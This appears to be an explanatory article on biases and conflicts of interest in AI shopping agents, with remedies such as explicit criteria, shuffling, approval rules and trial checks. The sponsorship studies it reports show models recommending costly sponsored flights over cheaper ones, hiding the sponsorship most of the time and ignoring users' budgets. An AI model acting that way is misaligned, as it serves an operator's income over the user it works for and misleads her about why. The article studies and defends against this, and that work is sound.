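| Plain | $50 | $30 | $20 | $5 |
| Adjustable | $70 | $45 | $25 | $0 |
| Adjustable, labelled "best seller" | $72 | $60 | $12 | $13 |

If the label leads the agent to buy the third lamp, the user loses $13, even though she gets the lamp she likes best.

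The size of a bias is a poor guide to this loss. Suppose listing a kettle first raises the agent's chance of buying it from 50% to 95%, but the other kettle is only 10 cents better for the user. That 45-point shift costs her 4.5 cents on average. If a label makes the agent 2 percentage points more likely to buy the wrong laptop, and that laptop is $600 worse for her, the label costs her $12 on average. The kettle bias still matters to sellers, since it nearly doubles one seller's sales.

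### A bias or a sponsor

An agent can also choose badly for the user because it serves someone else. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on taxation when people delegate to AI agents, distinguishes an agent that misunderstands its user from one that gives weight to another objective, such as a platform's sales. An agent can have both problems, or it can understand the user perfectly and still trade off her interests against the platform's.

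Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), at Princeton and the University of Washington, studied such a conflict in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. A model acting as a booking assistant had to recommend one of two flights. Its operator's instructions encouraged but didn't require it to favour certain airlines, chosen at random in each trial. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), who repeated the study in *Just Ask for a Table*, report that the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other, on a comparable schedule, cost $500 to $700.

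Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In a related test, the user asked to book a flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

Users who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for poorer users. Wu and colleagues express a user's benefit as

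$$U = V - \frac{c}{w}$$

where $V$ is the value of the flight, $c$ its cost and $w$ the user's wealth. With fares of $1,350 and $600, the loss is $750/w$, or 0.15 for someone with $5,000 and 0.00375 for someone with $200,000. By this measure, the expensive flight does the richer person 40 times less harm. She still pays $750 more and gets nothing for it.

When Maier and colleagues varied the details for GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the sponsored share by 78 to 80 points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7 points. The models therefore weren't simply maximising the company's income. GPT-3.5 Turbo plausibly followed the operator's suggestion unless the user clearly couldn't afford it. A control run without the sponsorship instruction would test this, because the model should keep favouring expensive flights only if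 it has a bias towards them rather than a conflict of interest.

### A user who thinks relatively

The loss is harder to define when the user's own choices are inconsistent. Suppose a user would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator but not on a $125 one, and asks an agent to shop for her. The agent could copy this habit, correct it or ask her about it.

The argument that an agent should copy her choices is based on autonomy. It is her money, and an agent that overrides her needs some standard for calling her choice a mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that inconsistency doesn't provide that standard. They cite an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational,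 but it doesn't show which price is wrong. Some economists try to work out what people would choose if they reasoned correctly, an approach called preference purification. According to the paper, this approach assumes that a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside each person's psychology.

In the calculator problem, too, the user's two answers conflict but don't show whether 20 minutes of her time is worth more or less than $5. An agent could make her consistent by recommending both trips or neither.

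The opposing argument appeals to what the user would want after thinking it over. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), people said which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then chose between lotteries. Those who broke an axiom they had endorsed could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit it. If the user would also disown her habit, an agent that copies it respects her wishes only superficially. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purifying preferences of bias without assuming that people have an inner rational agent. It bases this defense on whether a person's preferences fit together rather than on how she reasons.

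One objection is that some people may stand by their inconsistencies. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) discusses this possibility and notes that experiments on the question have involved some "education" or "preaching", which could push people towards the axioms. Choosing between lotteries is also very different from shopping. Even if the user wants to be consistent, someone still has to decide which of her choices should change.

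Much of this dispute disappears when the agent does the shopping. Infante and colleagues accept that people make mistakes when they choose between energy tariffs, because the product is identical and we can safely assume everyone prefers to pay less for it. Many of an agent's purchases are similar. If another equally reliable seller offers the same $400 headphones for $15 less, with the same delivery, the agent should buy the cheaper pair. Copying the user's habit of ignoring small percentage savings would cost her $15 for no benefit.

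The dispute matters when a saving comes with a drawback that only the user can judge, such as a drive, a longer wait or an unfamiliar seller. Asking the user is usually best here, since the agent can leave the product's price out of the question. It can ask, "Would you wait two more days to save $5?" and apply the answer to cheap and expensive products alike. Asking also suits people who want to keep control. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions.

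### Learning from past choices

An agent that learns from a user's purchase history will tend to copy her choices, including her mistakes. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared learning from past choices with following written instructions. In their experiment, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and described their preferences in writing to an AI agent, then faced 13 new pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices from the old ones, 71% from the written descriptions, and 65% with no information about the person. Two past choices could be enough to predict as well as the written description, if they came from informative questions.

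Past choices had the largest advantage for people who most often violated expected utility theory. But an agent scores higher on this measure by reproducing someone's errors than by avoiding them. Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard expected-utility model to each person's choices. It predicted 75% of the new choices, even though it can reproduce violations of the theory only as random error. An agent can apparently follow someone's taste for risk without copying their inconsistencies, at least for lotteries.

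People were poor judges of which method suited them. Where one agent did better than the other, 56% of participants picked the better one, which isn't significantly more than half.

### The agent and the person it replaces

A biased agent may still be worth using if the user would have done worse without it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) offers a simple model of this choice. Without its terms for users' misperceptions, the expected loss from delegating is

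$$E[b^2] + \theta^2$$

where $b$ is the AI's departure from what suits the average person, and $\theta$ is the distance between this user's tastes and the average. A user who decides for herself knows her own tastes but knows less about the situation. If her remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, she should delegate when $E[b^2] + \theta^2$ is less than $\sigma^2$.

For example, suppose an agent typically misjudges the right amount to spend on a hotel by $20, and the user's ideal is $30 away from the average person's. The expected loss from delegating is 20² + 30², or 1,300. If she would misjudge the local market by $40, the expected loss from booking the hotel herself is 40², or 1,600, so she should delegate. If her ideal is instead $50 from the average, the expected loss from delegating rises to 2,900, and she should book it herself. In the model, people who assume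 that the AI shares their tastes delegate more readily.

The best evidence on how AI changes people's own biases comes from *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy. BIT gave 3,793 adults in the UK and the US a series of hypothetical decisions. One group had no AI. The others could click for advice from Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw its advice by default, or used a version that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers.

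| Bias | What BIT measured | No AI | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Extra people who kept a worse meeting room after paying $300 instead of $30 | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Extra people who switched to a worse taxi route after one unlucky trip | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Rise in the median estimate of daily US births when a random number was 50,000 instead of 100 | About 24,000 | About 2,000 |
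| Decoy effect | Fall in the share choosing a cheap subscription after the addition of a decoy | 10 points | 30 points |

The advice reduced three biases but made the decoy effect larger. The model could mistake the expensive subscription for a trick when there was no decoy, and steer people towards the cheap one. When there was a decoy, it could correctly identify the trick but still recommend the option the decoy was meant to promote.

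The anchoring result may not apply to purchases where the model can't recall the right answer. The reflective version did little to reduce these four biases. When BIT later took the AI away and gave everyone new decoy and sunk-cost questions, the groups' results didn't differ significantly, so people hadn't learned to avoid the errors on their own.

Dropout weakens all of these comparisons. In the group without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those shown advice and 65% of those with the reflective version. The people who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that in the worst case some of the effects could shrink a lot or reverse. The trial also tested advice rather than delegation, so people could reject what the AI recommended. That protects them from bad recommendations, but it also explains how a 16-point sunk-cost gap could remain when the recommendations were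 sensible.

### Prompts that ask for rationality

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be rational. Bini and colleagues told their twelve models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference-based questions and 3.3 points on belief-based ones, though the second result was only weakly significant. The researchers call the improvement economically modest. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational answers on preference-based questions by 3.9 points.

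More detailed prompts didn't help. On three questions about prospect theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the rational-investor prompt had no reliable effect. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human errors, which ended by telling the model to avoid those errors, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like ones by about 20.

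Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information hindered the models. The models may instead have copied a pattern in the summary. Similarly, the models Yechiam and Tarabeih tested became more loss averse after reading papers that reported loss aversion. Testing an equally long text on another subject would help distinguish the two explanations. Reasoning models, which Bini's team didn't test, might make better use of the procedure.

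### Explicit criteria and budgets

Telling the agent how to choose has worked much better, at least against sponsorship. Maier and colleagues added one of four short instructions to the user's flight request and tested ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added instruction | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
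|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last instruction combines the table with a rule for choosing. The rule alone produced most of the improvement, although the paper's title credits the table. The table seems to have helped GPT-4o, which chose the sponsored flight 13% of the time with the rule alone and never with both. The starting figure of 46.9% depends on which model classified the answers, since it was 65% and 71% with two other classifiers. The rates after the instructions changed much less between classifiers.

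Users can apparently protect themselves better than operators' instructions can protect them. An operator instruction to serve only the customer cut GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. In the original study, the same approach backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

An explicit rule has limits, though. "Cheapest acceptable" suits only a user who wants the cheapest acceptable flight. Models can also stray from a rule, as those tested by Zheng and colleagues did when they responded to irrelevant reviews despite having an exact rule. A stated budget isn't fully reliable either. When Wu and colleagues gave users only enough money for the cheaper ticket, models still recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. A spending limit in the payment system would block such a purchase, but the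 agent could still choose badly within the limit.

Many users will also struggle to write good criteria. Ellis and Huang had Claude write descriptions of people's preferences from their 13 choices. Agents using these descriptions predicted 73% of later choices, about the same as agents using the choices themselves. Descriptions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own. An agent could draft a user's criteria from a few past purchases and let her correct them, so she could reject a habit she doesn't want copied. This use of the method is only a proposal.

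### Shuffling, repetition and code

The next three remedies are mostly proposals for shopping agents, though some related experiments suggest where they would help.

Software could shuffle the products before the model reads them. Shuffling them once stops a seller from profiting from the top position, but it doesn't make the agent more accurate. Suppose an agent picks the better of two kettles 90% of the time when that kettle comes first and 60% when it comes second. With a random order, it picks the better one 75% of the time.

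Repeating the choice helps more. If the runs are independent and each uses a new random order, the majority of three runs picks the better kettle 84% of the time, and the majority of five picks it 90%. But repetition lowers accuracy when the error doesn't depend on order. If the agent overvalues ratings and picks the better kettle only 40% of the time in any order, the majority of three is right 35% of the time.

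Rewording the request between runs can likewise expose an answer that depends on the wording, like those in Zhang and colleagues' study of stated probabilities, but not a stable preference for the wrong option. Wu and colleagues reworded the sponsorship instruction twice and found no significant change in what the models recommended, so a user who compared the answers would have been reassured to see them agree on the expensive flight.

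Doing the calculations in code could remove errors of arithmetic and relative thinking. The agent would enter each product's price, delivery charge and value to the user, and a program would work out the net benefits in dollars. The closest tested remedy is Hayes and colleagues' instruction to estimate every payout before choosing, which removed a bias that a plain record of payouts had not removed. But the model still supplies the inputs. If it has anchored on a false "was $399" label and enters too high a value for the headphones, the program's answer will be wrong.

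### When to ask for approval

A user could require the agent to get approval for any purchase above a certain price. This rule is simple, but price is only a rough guide to how much she could lose. Buying a standard $1,000 laptop from the cheaper of two reliable sellers carries little risk, but in an example from Ellis and Huang, an agent told to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington might choose a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover.

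A better rule would have the agent ask when the expected loss from choosing without asking is greater than the value of the time the user would spend answering. If there is a 20% chance she would prefer another flight, and the wrong one would leave her $150 worse off, asking is worth up to $30 of her time. This assumes the agent can estimate both numbers and that she would choose correctly, so a fixed price limit is still useful as a backup.

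Approval also works only if the user can see what she is turning down. An approval request that shows the best rejected option, its full price and the reason for rejecting it would let her catch more errors than one that shows only the basket. However, Reusens and colleagues point out that there is no global consensus on who is responsible for a bad purchase, and that the question remains even when the user has approved the agent's recommendation.

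### Checks before delegating

A user can run a few cheap checks before she gives an agent real money. These are proposals based on the experiments, and nobody has yet shown how much they save:

- Find out whether the agent's operator earns money from particular sellers, and ask for a neutral comparison that includes total prices.
- State trade-offs in dollars, such as how much a day's faster delivery is worth, so that the agent doesn't have to guess or apply a percentage.
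- Give the agent the same shopping task in separate sessions, with the products in a different order, and see whether its choice changes.
- Have it repeat some past purchases for which she knows the best choice, then compare its average loss with her own, including the value of the time she would have spent.

Trial purchases can miss rare but expensive errors. An agent that makes a costly mistake in 2% of purchases has a 67% chance of getting through 20 trial purchases without one. If each mistake costs $500, that adds an average of $10 per purchase, so a spending limit is worth keeping even after a perfect trial.
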